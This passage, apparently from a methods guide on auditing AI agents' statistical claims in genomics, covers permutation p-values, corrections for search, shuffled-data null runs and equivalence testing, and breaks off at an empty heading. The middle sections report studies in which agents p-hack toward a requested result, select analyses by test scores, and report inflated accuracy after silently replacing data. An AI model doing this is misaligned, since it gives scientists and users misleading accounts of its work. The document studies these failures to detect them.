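| 0.05 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 999 | about 100,000 |
| 0.0000025 | 399,999 | about 40 million |

The last row uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 by 20,000 genes. Even with 400,000 shuffles, a gene passes only if no shuffle matches its result.

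These numbers apply to label permutation and to large collections of random signatures. A random-gene null has far fewer distinct draws, one for each gene in the dataset. With 20,000 genes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20,000, or 0.00005, and any draws beyond those 20,000 only repeat genes the auditor has already tested. It is simpler to compute the statistic for every gene and report the exact rank, which has no Monte Carlo error.

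### Stopping early

If 30 of the first 50 random signatures outperform the agent's, there is little point in drawing thousands more. Stoepker and Castro trace the oldest rule for stopping early to Besag and Clifford (1991). The auditor fixes a target *h* and a maximum *M* in advance, then draws until *h* null values are at least as extreme as the agent's or *M* draws are complete. If the auditor reaches the target at draw *ℓ*, the p-value is *h*/*ℓ*. Otherwise it is the usual (*b* + 1)/(*M* + 1).

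The p-value *h*/*ℓ* is valid because the probability of reaching the target at draw *ℓ* or later is also *h*/*ℓ*. This happens only if the first *ℓ* − 1 draws contain at most *h* − 1 extreme values, and the number of extreme values among them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *ℓ* − 1. With *h* = 10, a signature whose true p-value is 0.4 needs about 25 draws. Some methods, such as *CircaFMM* (2026), which finds genes with daily rhythms, instead use the counts at the stopping point in the usual formula. This gives (*h* + 1)/(*ℓ* + 1), which is slightly larger than *h*/*ℓ* and therefore safe.

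The Besag–Clifford p-value is valid only at the planned stopping point. An auditor who stops as soon as the running value drops below 0.05 will get too many false positives. Newer methods allow stopping at any time. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) extends the rule so that sampling can also stop early when the result is significant. With *h* = 10, the p-value is at most 0.05 if the tenth extreme value comes at draw 200 or later. The auditor can be certain of this once 190 draws have fallen short of the agent's value. With a fixed plan of 999 draws, the auditor cannot be certain that the p-value is at most 0.05 before draw 950. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses this kind of rule to make shuffling practical for tests on thousands of genes.

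*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) treats the test as a gambling game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets on whether the draw will be extreme, meaning at least as large as the agent's value. If the null hypothesis is true and *ℓ* of the first *t* − 1 draws were extreme, draw *t* has probability (*ℓ* + 1)/(*t* + 1) of being extreme. The payouts follow these odds, so under the null hypothesis the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars. With one of the suggested settings, this takes 39 draws if none is extreme, or at most 200 if no more than five are.

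The betting test, however, gives little information beyond a yes or no. Stoepker and Castro tried several methods on a plant-growth experiment with a true p-value of 0.024. The betting test needed 167 draws on average but missed the significant result in 1.7% of runs. Their own method needed 1,821 draws on average and missed it in none of 10,000 runs. It reports a cautious upper limit on the p-value, and the auditor chooses the acceptable risk of understating the true value (they suggest 0.00001). The auditor can also stop, publish and later continue from the same draws, which is useful when each draw is slow. For most signature audits, a fixed number of draws is probably fast enough, and easier for others to check.

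### Estimating very small p-values

Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, estimate p-values that would otherwise need an impractical number of draws. They fit a curve to the most extreme null values and extend it to the agent's value. The curve is a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which approximates the tails of many other distributions:

*p* ≈ (*k*/*m*) × (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

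Here *k* is the number of null values in the tail, *y* is the distance from the start of the tail to the agent's value, and *σ* and *ξ* are the fitted scale and shape. For a true p-value of 0.00001 and normally distributed null values, Knijnenburg and colleagues needed about 62,000 draws, compared with 260,000 for simple counting.

The method approximates the p-value by fitting a curve to the most extreme null values, but only if fewer than ten null values are at least as extreme as the observed one, since counting works well otherwise. It starts with the 250 most extreme values and drops ten at a time until the curve passes a goodness-of-fit test. If the curve never passes, the method does not apply.

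When *ξ* is negative, the fitted curve ends at a finite value, and any observed value beyond that point gets a p-value of zero again. In simulations in *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026), this happened to nearly half of the p-values with 50 samples per group and 1,000 shuffles. *permApprox* avoids this by forcing the curve to end beyond the observed value. It uses the curve only when the empirical p-value is below twice the significance threshold, and returns to the empirical p-value if no curve fits.

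Knijnenburg and colleagues suggested cubing the statistics to avoid the zeros. Cubing keeps their order, so it doesn't affect an empirical p-value, but it does change a fitted one. Peschel and colleagues found that it made the fitted p-values too large. An auditor who fits a tail should therefore report the scale of the statistic. Fitting a tail to single random genes makes little sense, because a rank of one in a million has no clear meaning in a dataset with 20,000 genes.

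### Choices that change the answer

Small decisions about counting can affect the p-value as much as the number of draws does. In the six-patient example, the agent's signature of genes 1 and 2 had a concordance index of 0.87, and three of the ten random pairs scored at least that high.

| How the auditor counts | Empirical p-value |
|---|---|
| One tail, ties count as extreme, random pairs exclude genes 1 and 2 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
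| The same, but ties do not count | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| The same as the top row, but two tails by distance from 0.5 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| The same as the top row, but two tails by doubling | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| The same as the top row, but random pairs may include gene 1 or gene 2 | 9/21 = 0.43 |

The agent claimed that high scores predict early relapse, so a one-tailed test is appropriate. A two-tailed test is needed when the claim doesn't specify a direction. The two-tailed methods give different p-values here because most random pairs score above 0.5. Doubling the smaller tail is safer because it does not assume that the null distribution is symmetric around 0.5. A one-tailed test also needs a score with a definite direction. The sign of the first principal component is arbitrary, so the code has to set it by the same rule for every signature, for instance by making the score increase with the average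 expression of the signature's genes.

Genes 3 and 5 tie with the agent's signature. Counting ties as extreme is always valid, though slightly too cautious. Hemerik and Goeman also give an exact method that counts a random fraction of the ties, including the agent's own value. Here it could produce any p-value from 0.18 to 0.36, so two auditors could report different results from the same draws. The cautious count therefore suits an audit better. Computers sometimes store equal values as slightly different numbers, and rounding before the comparison prevents missed ties.

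Excluding the proposed genes from the random draws gives a cleaner comparison with other genes, but the proof requires draws that may overlap with the agent's signature, because randomly chosen signatures can overlap with one another. In the example, allowing overlap adds ten pairs that contain gene 1 or gene 2, and five of them reach 0.87. Overlap hardly matters in a real genome, where a random set of 20 genes out of 20,000 contains on average 0.02 of the agent's 20. In a panel of 200 genes, it would contain two on average, and the auditor should report the p-value both with and without the proposed genes in the draws.

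Drawing with replacement, so that the same shuffle can come up twice, makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth compare two groups of five samples using 100 random shuffles. If none matches the observed result, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. With thousands or more possible signatures, the difference is negligible.

Hazard ratios depend on the spread of the score. In the six patients, the relapse rate rises about 2.9-fold for each one-unit increase in the score. Doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the ratio to √2.9, or 1.7. An average of unrelated genes varies little between patients, so one unit is a large difference, and the hazard ratio can look extreme for that reason alone. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation before fitting the model removes this effect. Correlations and concordance indices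 do not need this step.

### More draws do not replace samples

As in the CDO1 test, extra null draws add no information about other patients or cell lines. In label permutation, the sample size also limits how low the p-value can be. Two groups of five samples allow 252 arrangements, so the lowest possible one-tailed p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. Two groups of three allow only 20, which raises the minimum to 0.05. One of the Kosmos claims is based on four cell lines, which have 24 possible orderings, so the minimum is 0.042.

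Comparing a gene with 10,000 random genes can produce a p-value of 0.0001 even with four cell lines, which obscures how much a small number of cell lines limits the test. Suppose that a gene's true correlation with the radiation response is 0.4 and that all other genes are unrelated to it. With 16 cell lines, 5% of the unrelated genes will have correlations above 0.43 by chance. The real gene exceeds that threshold only about 45% of the time, whether the auditor draws a thousand random genes or a million. With 100 cell lines, the threshold falls to 0.17, and the real gene exceeds it about 99% of the time.

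### From counts to a reported p-value

In another invented example, an agent claims that a high score on a 12-gene signature predicts early relapse in 140 patients. The signature's concordance index is 0.66. The auditor plans a one-tailed test with 4,999 random 12-gene signatures and a threshold of 0.05, and decides in advance that ties and failed runs will count against the claim.

| Result of the random signature | Number |
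|---|---|
| Higher index than the agent's | 183 |
| Same index | 6 |
| No score, because the code failed | 2 |
| Lower index | 4,808 |

*b* is 183 + 6 + 2, or 191, so the p-value is (191 + 1)/(4,999 + 1), or 0.038. Its standard error is √(0.038 × 0.962/4,999), or 0.0027, which gives a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.044. The whole interval is below 0.05, so more draws are unlikely to change the result. With 499 draws and a p-value of 0.040, the interval would have been 0.023 to 0.057, and the auditor would have needed more draws. Doubling the p-value for a two-tailed test would have given 0.077, so the plan had to specify the direction.

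The Monte Carlo interval does not include the uncertainty from having only 140 patients. When the auditor resamples the patients 1,000 times, the signature ranks between the 78th and 99th percentiles of the random signatures in 95% of the resamples. The auditor reports that the signature ranked these patients better than 96% of random signatures did (one-tailed *p* = 0.038, Monte Carlo interval 0.033 to 0.044, 4,999 draws), and gives the much wider percentile range beside it.

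## Allowing for what the agent searched

The p-value of 0.038 for the 12-gene signature in 140 patients is correct if the agent proposed only that signature, but agents rarely propose just one. Kosmos averages 166 data-analysis runs per objective, and if each run contained one test of a true null hypothesis, about eight would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If an auditor then tests those eight against random genes in the same data, as if the agent had named them in advance, most will pass again.

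### The best of many candidates

Suppose an agent tries *M* candidates, none of which has any merit, and reports the one with the lowest p-value. Each candidate has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing a given value *p*. If the candidates are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, so at least one reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

This is the corrected p-value for the best candidate. If the agent had tried five signatures before reporting the one with a p-value of 0.038, the corrected value would be 0.18. With 20 signatures it would be 0.54, and with 100 it would be 0.98. When *M* × *p* is small, the formula gives almost exactly *M* × *p*, which is the Bonferroni correction.

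A random-gene audit can fail completely when the agent chose its gene by searching the data. Suppose an agent correlates all 15,000 genes in a dataset with the outcome and reports the strongest. An auditor who compares that gene with 10,000 others will find that it beats them all, for an empirical p-value of 0.0001. The same would happen if the data were random numbers, because some gene always has the strongest correlation. The p-value formula is valid only if the agent's gene is exchangeable with the random ones, and selecting the gene for its strong correlation violates that condition.

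Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, calculate how strong the best result typically looks when there is no real effect. If each analysis gives a value from a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.1 and the best of a million about 4.8. This value rises slowly with the number of analyses, but an agent can easily run ten times as many.

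### Repeating the selection in every null draw

The signatures that an agent tries in one session are often variants of one another, so they can't be assumed to be independent. A *maximum-statistic null* doesn't require that assumption. To build one, the auditor applies the agent's selection rule to every null draw and keeps only the best result from each.

In the six-patient example, suppose the agent tried all 21 pairs of the seven genes and reported genes 3 and 4, which rank the patients perfectly. For that pair alone, only one of the 720 ways of matching scores to outcomes gives a perfect ranking, so the p-value is 1/720, or 0.0014. To allow for the search, the auditor counts the arrangements in which at least one of the 21 pairs ranks the patients perfectly. There are 13, so the adjusted p-value is 13/720, or 0.018. The formula for 21 independent candidates gives 0.029, which is too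 high because some pairs put the patients in the same order as each other, and six pairs give tied scores and so can never rank the patients perfectly.

For a random-signature null, the auditor replaces each single draw with a batch of draws. If the agent kept the best of 20 signatures, the auditor draws 20 random ones, keeps the best and repeats this a few thousand times. If the agent also screened genes for their association with relapse, every batch has to go through the same screening.

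Part of the selection is easy to leave out. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* derived its signature in three stages. Of 33,297 transcripts, it kept the 7,374 whose levels differed between tumours and normal tissue, then the 225 genes among them that predicted survival in 70 patients. A classification algorithm reduced these to 36 genes. The 36-gene signature predicted survival in three of four further cohorts.

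For comparison, the researchers built more than 5 million random signatures, each from a random pool of 225 genes, with the same algorithm and validated them the same way. Of these, 1,138 (about one in 4,400) succeeded in all three cohorts, and 0.19% did better overall than the published signature. None succeeded in the fourth cohort, but this is weak evidence about random genes because the published signature failed there too, the cohort had only 30 patients, and the random signatures also had to pass a correction for multiple testing.

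However, the random pools came from all genes, while the researchers had chosen their own 225 because those genes predicted survival. The 0.19% therefore comes from comparing a screened pool with unscreened ones, which is decent evidence that screening for survival helps. To find out whether these 36 genes are special, the researchers would have had to start each draw from a random list of 7,374 transcripts and repeat the survival screen on it.

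### Agents that find what the user wants

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. The agents could vary the weighting, the exclusions, the adjustment for other variables and the construction of the outcome, as long as their choices were defensible. Both succeeded. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855).

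The two results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. For the same 10 nanomoles, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent needed only a less precise analysis to reach its goal. The first agent's effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Still, someone who read only one report would have come away with a clear conclusion that depended on the prompt.

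In a larger test, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*) gave four agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single honest test would produce one 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%. The prompt encourages agents to search for a significant result, so the rates would probably be lower with neutral instructions.

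On real data, behaviour varied between agents. With data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

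An agent can also search when it turns estimates into a verdict. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had to select, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. One agent's verdict flipped, although its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, the other agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. An auditor who checks only the estimates would miss both changes.

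Users also contribute to the search. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), people testing new versions of a product asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. Even if an agent doesn't suggest this, a user can rerun it until it gives the result they want. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that AI analysts with the same data and hypothesis differed substantially in their effect sizes, p-values and conclusions. Changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results, even among runs that an AI auditor had judged sound. Human analysts also disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a study in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and disagreed on the sign of the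 effect. However, few people could commission that many human analyses and publish only the one they preferred, which is much easier to do with an agent.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selection and leakage in two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. They invented a classification task so that the models could not have seen it before. To test for selection, they gave each system five candidate projects and reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. Test scores should not affect the choice, but The AI Scientist v2 picked that project in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

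To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that did not use those labels could reach an accuracy of only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs after replacing the dataset with a subsample or with data it had created, and its papers did not always mention the replacement. Both systems used models that are now old, so the rates may have changed, but the design flaw, in which the component that picks the winner can see the test scores, does not depend on the model.

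### What a convincing result is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa use a *likelihood ratio* to express how much such searching weakens the evidence from a convincing result. The ratio is the probability that the process produces a convincing result when the claim is true, divided by the probability that it does so when the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. Most competent processes produce convincing results when the claim is true, so the ratio depends mainly on how often they do so when it is false.

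In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a single analysis has a 2% chance of producing a convincing result when the claim is false. They describe this as 50 *effective options*, the reciprocal of 2%. A reader who sees one striking result among a million that the system could have produced wrongly takes the probability of a lucky hit to be one in a million. If the system tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the probability rises to 1 − 0.98^20, or 0.33. With a power of 0.9, the ratios of power to these three probabilities are very different.

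| How the reader counts | Probability of convincing if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hit among a million options | 0.000001 | 900,000 | Almost 100% |
| One analysis, 50 effective options | 0.02 | 45 | 83% |
| Best of 20 analyses | 0.33 | 2.7 | 23% |

The last ratio is slightly too low, because 20 attempts also make a true claim more likely to look convincing. But even if a true claim always looked convincing, the ratio would be only 3.0. After about 35 analyses, a false claim is more likely than not to look convincing.

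Leakage can remove the evidence that remains after allowing for the search. Kamitani and Shirakawa account for leakage by averaging the probabilities for clean and leaked analyses, weighted by how likely each is. If leakage has a weight of 10% and a leaked analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the probability for one analysis rises from 0.02 to 0.108. The ratio for the best of 20 then falls to 1.0, which means the result provides no evidence for the claim.

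The same arithmetic applies to a random-signature audit. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 20 effective options, so if the agent named a gene in advance and the gene passes a test with a power of 0.45, the likelihood ratio is 20 × 0.45 = 9. A well-written explanation of the gene's role doesn't raise this ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa prove that processing after the measurement can't add information about the target, provided that no other information about the target enters from outside.

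They concede that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference and that the number of analyses has no single correct value, since nobody can list everything an agent might have tried. They therefore recommend measuring the probability instead of calculating it. The measurement has to cover the entire procedure, including the choice of what to report, because a control that tests only the final step doesn't account for the search.

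### Running the whole agent on shuffled data

For an agent that looks for genes related to relapse, an auditor can carry out this measurement as follows.

1. Fix the model version, prompt, tools and time limit of the original run.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients and leave the expression table unchanged.
3. Give the agent the shuffled data and the original objective in a fresh session.
4. Record how many significant claims it reports, and the lowest p-value among them.
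5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles.
6. Compare the original run with these null runs.

Runs may use different statistics, such as correlations or hazard ratios, but p-values put them on a common scale. Suppose the original run produced 12 significant claims, and 19 null runs produced seven on average. Then about seven of the 12 would be expected even if there were nothing to find. If the lowest p-value in exactly one null run was at least as low as the lowest in the original run, the corrected p-value for the agent's best claim is (1 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.10.

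In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with every column shuffled separately. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). To pass, a dataset needed an average answer above 50 on the real data and little overlap between the real and shuffled answers.

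Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on Californian schools, averaged 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with the answers to noise. The agent usually answered no on the five that failed both, which makes those failures less alarming. But every dataset had at least one run that answered yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have received an unsupported claim from any of the six that failed at least one check. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance, or because it tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value.

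Asking an agent how far to trust a result is no substitute for null runs. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent predict how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

The main drawback is cost. At $43 per run, the average for an attempt in BixBench3, 19 null runs would cost about $800 and 99 about $4,300, whereas scoring thousands of random signatures costs almost nothing. Stopping early can save money. For example, an auditor who planned to stop at the third null run that matches the original, and reaches it on the fifth run, can stop there with a p-value of 0.6. In the study by Rewolinski and colleagues, most classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more.

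### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling every column separately removes the correlations between genes, so the expression table looks nothing like real data, and an agent may notice. Gunsilius and colleagues often saw agents react to unusual features of a dataset. Shuffling only the outcomes keeps the co-expression but breaks the link between relapse and known predictors such as tumour stage. An agent that normally checks for such predictors could become suspicious or take a different path than it would with real data. Shuffling the outcomes together with the clinical variables preserves that link, but the genes then lose their connection to stage as well as to relapse.

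Null runs with shuffled outcomes also test only the self-contained hypothesis, so an agent can pass even if its choice of genes is no better than random. To test that choice, an auditor could shuffle the gene names instead. The data would keep every association with relapse, but an agent that relied on what it knew about DNA repair genes would in effect be drawing genes at random. If its signatures predicted relapse equally well under the wrong names, its biological knowledge had contributed nothing. An agent that had screened all genes for association would pick the same rows of data whatever the names. This null model also has a weakness, since an agent might detect the shuffling if, for example, a gene found only on the Y chromosome appears to be active in women.

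Gunsilius and colleagues avoid shuffling. They draw many random parts of the original dataset and run the agent's final code on each, which is cheap. They then rerun the agent itself on some parts where the p-value is at least as low as the original and on some where it is higher, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If these shares are *a*₁ and *a*₀, the corrected p-value is

*p* *a*₁ / (*p* *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

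If the original p-value is 0.01 and the agent returns to its analysis in 60% of the favourable parts but 20% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.029. If the two shares are equal, the p-value stays at 0.01, because the results did not influence the agent's choice of analysis.

In simulations, this brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The theory requires the parts to be small compared with the dataset, so it suits a survey of thousands of people much better than a study of 140 patients, and it is unworkable with 16 cell lines. It also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. The reruns take most of the time, since in some experiments an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run it.

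### Logs and corrections for multiple testing

Keeping a complete log of the search takes fewer resources than null runs and helps reveal faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults in AI-generated research projects, half of which contained one. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it still flagged 30% of the faultless projects.

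A log gives only a lower bound on how much the agent searched. It leaves out earlier sessions the user discarded and analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different. Even the recorded choices are hard to count. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit a predefined list of categories. One response is to treat the logged analyses from many runs as a distribution and judge a finding against it, as in the "agentic bootstrap" of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026).

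If the log contains every test, standard corrections apply. The table shows their effect on five claims, tested in this order, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30.

| Procedure | Rule at the 5% level | What it limits | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Keep every p-value up to 0.05 | The error rate of each single test | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/5, and keep the *k* smallest | The expected share of false claims among those kept | 3 |
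| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure | The probability of keeping any false claim | 2 |
| Bonferroni | Keep every p-value up to 0.05/5 | The probability of keeping any false claim | 1 |
| LORD | Set each threshold from the earlier results only | The expected share of false claims, at any point in the sequence | 0 |

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, however the tests depend on one another, and never keeps fewer claims, so it is the better choice when each surviving claim will lead to an expensive experiment. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is suitable when a scientist wants to shortlist 75 to 100 claims and can tolerate a few errors. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but tests of claims from a single dataset may not satisfy either condition.

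Both procedures need all the p-values before making any decision, but an agent may keep testing for weeks and use each result to choose the next test. *Online* procedures such as LORD decide on each claim as it arrives. In LORD, each test uses up a little of the permitted error, and each discovery adds some back. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Compared with no correction, LORD cut the share of discoveries that were false from 41% to 1.1%, but it also cut the share of true effects detected from 64% to 29%. With the settings in that simulation, the first claim in a sequence needs a p-value below about 0.0003, so LORD keeps none of the five claims in the table.

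### Data the agent has not seen

An auditor who tests a single claim on held-out data does not need these corrections for the search, because luck in the original data does not carry over to new patients. An auditor who tests ten claims corrects for ten, even if the agent ran thousands of analyses to find them. Nusrat and Nusrat tested the Kosmos claims on the datasets that Kosmos had already analysed, and acknowledge that independent data would have been better.

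Held-out data becomes a less reliable test if an agent sees each result before proposing its next claim, because the agent can gradually adapt to those patients. Sargsyan's solution is to give every claim its own part of the data, fixed in advance, but this leaves fewer patients for each test. Dividing 140 held-out patients among ten claims leaves 14 per claim, too few to detect most real effects.

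An agent must also be unable to read the held-out data. Sargsyan runs the agent's code in an environment where the operating system has removed the held-out file, so the code cannot open it even with the exact path. This doesn't help if the agent can get the data elsewhere. Most tumour cohorts are public, and a language model may have read the papers that list which genes predicted survival in them. If the model proposes a gene and then confirms it in such a cohort, it may have learned of the gene from papers on that same cohort. Data published after the model's training ended are safer if the agent cannot search the web, and unpublished data are safer still.

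Preregistration has a similar gap. Writing the plan before the analysis normally rules out a search, but if the data already exist, a user can run the agent first and register the winning analysis afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with studies in which a language model generates or labels the data. It proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can have tuned the analysis to it. The equivalent for a gene signature is to register the test before a hospital releases data on its next group of patients.

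Fa and Culjak go further and argue that only experiments can narrow down the hypotheses. When an agent writes software, every failed test eliminates a wrong program, but reanalysing the same biological data mostly adds explanations that fit. They want scientists to treat an agent's claims as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and to publish each claim with the best attempt to refute it. Since agents make such attempts easy, reviewers could have an agent try to refute a paper's main result. Fa and Culjak mention a system that already automates refutation attempts using e-values, a measure of evidence that suits repeated testing, but it works only on existing databases.

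Their position seems too strong for purely predictive claims. If a signature does no better than the best of 20 random ones, or fails in a large cohort the agent has never seen, existing data are enough to reject the claim that it predicts unusually well. Reanalysis can also expose a coding error or an association that disappears within tumour subtypes. It is much less useful for choosing between causal explanations that predict the same data, such as the competing explanations for CDO1's correlation with the radiation response.

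## Deciding between supported, refuted and inconclusive

After correcting for the agent's search, the auditor has to reach a verdict. Allowing only yes or no would force a decision on claims the data can't settle. The experts who checked Kosmos could at first mark a statement as unsure, but Mitchener and colleagues then clarified the unclear statements and asked for a definite "supported" or "refuted". Clearer wording does not help when the dataset is too small to answer the question.

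The checklist by Nusrat and Nusrat has three verdicts (supported, refuted and inconclusive) and bases them on where the result falls relative to the null distribution. That position alone cannot distinguish "refuted" from "inconclusive", because a result in the middle of the null distribution may come from a false claim or from too little data. The rule below therefore adds effect size and a test in new data. A claim must meet the conditions in all of the first three rows to count as supported.

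| Verdict | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A p-value below the threshold, corrected for the search, against the null model that matches the claim | Otherwise luck, or a signal that most genes share, could explain the result |
| Supported | An effect larger than the smallest one that would matter | With enough patients, even a trivial effect has a low p-value |
| Supported | The same result in held-out data | Luck in the original patients does not carry over to new ones |
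| Refuted | Evidence that the effect is smaller than the claim requires | Failing to detect an effect is not evidence that it is small |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | The data are compatible with both a true and a false claim |

A claim that passed in the original data but has no held-out data is at best inconclusive under this rule, and the auditor should report that it passed in the original data.

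### Why a large p-value does not refute a claim

The *power* of a test is the probability that a true claim passes it. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power still misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time, and that studies with less power miss it more often.

In the earlier example of a gene whose true correlation with the radiation response is 0.4, the test had a power of about 45% with 16 cell lines and 99% with 100. With 16 cell lines, a true claim therefore fails 55% of the time, while a false one fails 95% of the time. A failed test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. If the claim had an even chance of being true beforehand, it still has a 37% chance afterwards. With 100 cell lines, the same failure would lower the chance to about 1%.

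Some designs have no statistical power. One of the Kosmos claims rests on four cell lines, and shuffling them cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/24, or 0.083, so no data could pass at the 5% level. Comparing against random genes does not solve this problem, because about 8% of unrelated genes would also order four cell lines perfectly in one direction or the other. Failing a test that no data could pass does not refute a claim.

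According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several fields wrongly conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that there is no effect. An AI agent trained on these papers could easily make the same mistake when it audits another agent's claims.

### Showing that an effect is too small

Statistical procedures can show that an effect is too small to matter, once someone has decided how small that is, but none can show that it is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their pain falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. That makes 9 millimetres a reasonable *smallest effect size of interest*.

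*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is below the upper limit of what counts as negligible, and the other tests whether it is above the lower limit. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely between the limits. If an agent claims that a high score predicts early relapse, only the test against the upper limit is needed, because an effect in the opposite direction also contradicts the claim.

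Suppose an agent claims that a signature substantially raises the risk of relapse. *Conditional equivalence testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) reports that a hazard ratio of 1.3 or less has counted as small in cancer trials. The auditor therefore uses 1.3 per standard deviation of the score as the smallest effect of interest. The table shows five invented results from held-out patients. The p-values are for the null hypothesis of no association.

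| Hazard ratio | 90% interval | Two-sided p-value | Verdict on effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 1.40 to 2.06 | 0.000006 | Large enough |
| 1.45 | 1.10 to 1.91 | 0.027 | Inconclusive |
| 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.29 | 0.00003 | Refuted |
| 1.08 | 0.96 to 1.22 | 0.30 | Refuted |
| 1.08 | 0.80 to 1.46 | 0.67 | Inconclusive |

The last two rows have the same hazard ratio, but only the more precise estimate, which also has the lower p-value, rules out 1.3. The result in the third row is highly significant and still refutes the claim, because the association is real but smaller than the agent said. Campbell and Gustafson's procedure tests for significance first, so it would classify this result as positive, and they suggest describing such cases as "significant yet not meaningful". For an audit, it seems better to compare the interval with the claim first and report the small association alongside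 the verdict.

The same method works for claims about specificity. The auditor subtracts the median concordance index of the random signatures from the agent's index, resamples the patients to get an interval for the difference, and compares that interval with the smallest advantage worth having. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, also describes Bayesian alternatives.

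Choosing the limit is the hard part. Almost any claim can be refuted if the limit is too generous, and almost none can if it is too strict. Agents rarely say how large an effect they mean, so the auditor has to take the limit from the field or the planned use before seeing the results. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI companions, handles doubts about the limit, for example, by using a main limit of 0.20 and a stricter one of 0.15. It reports a comparison as undetermined if the two lead to different verdicts.

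### Severity

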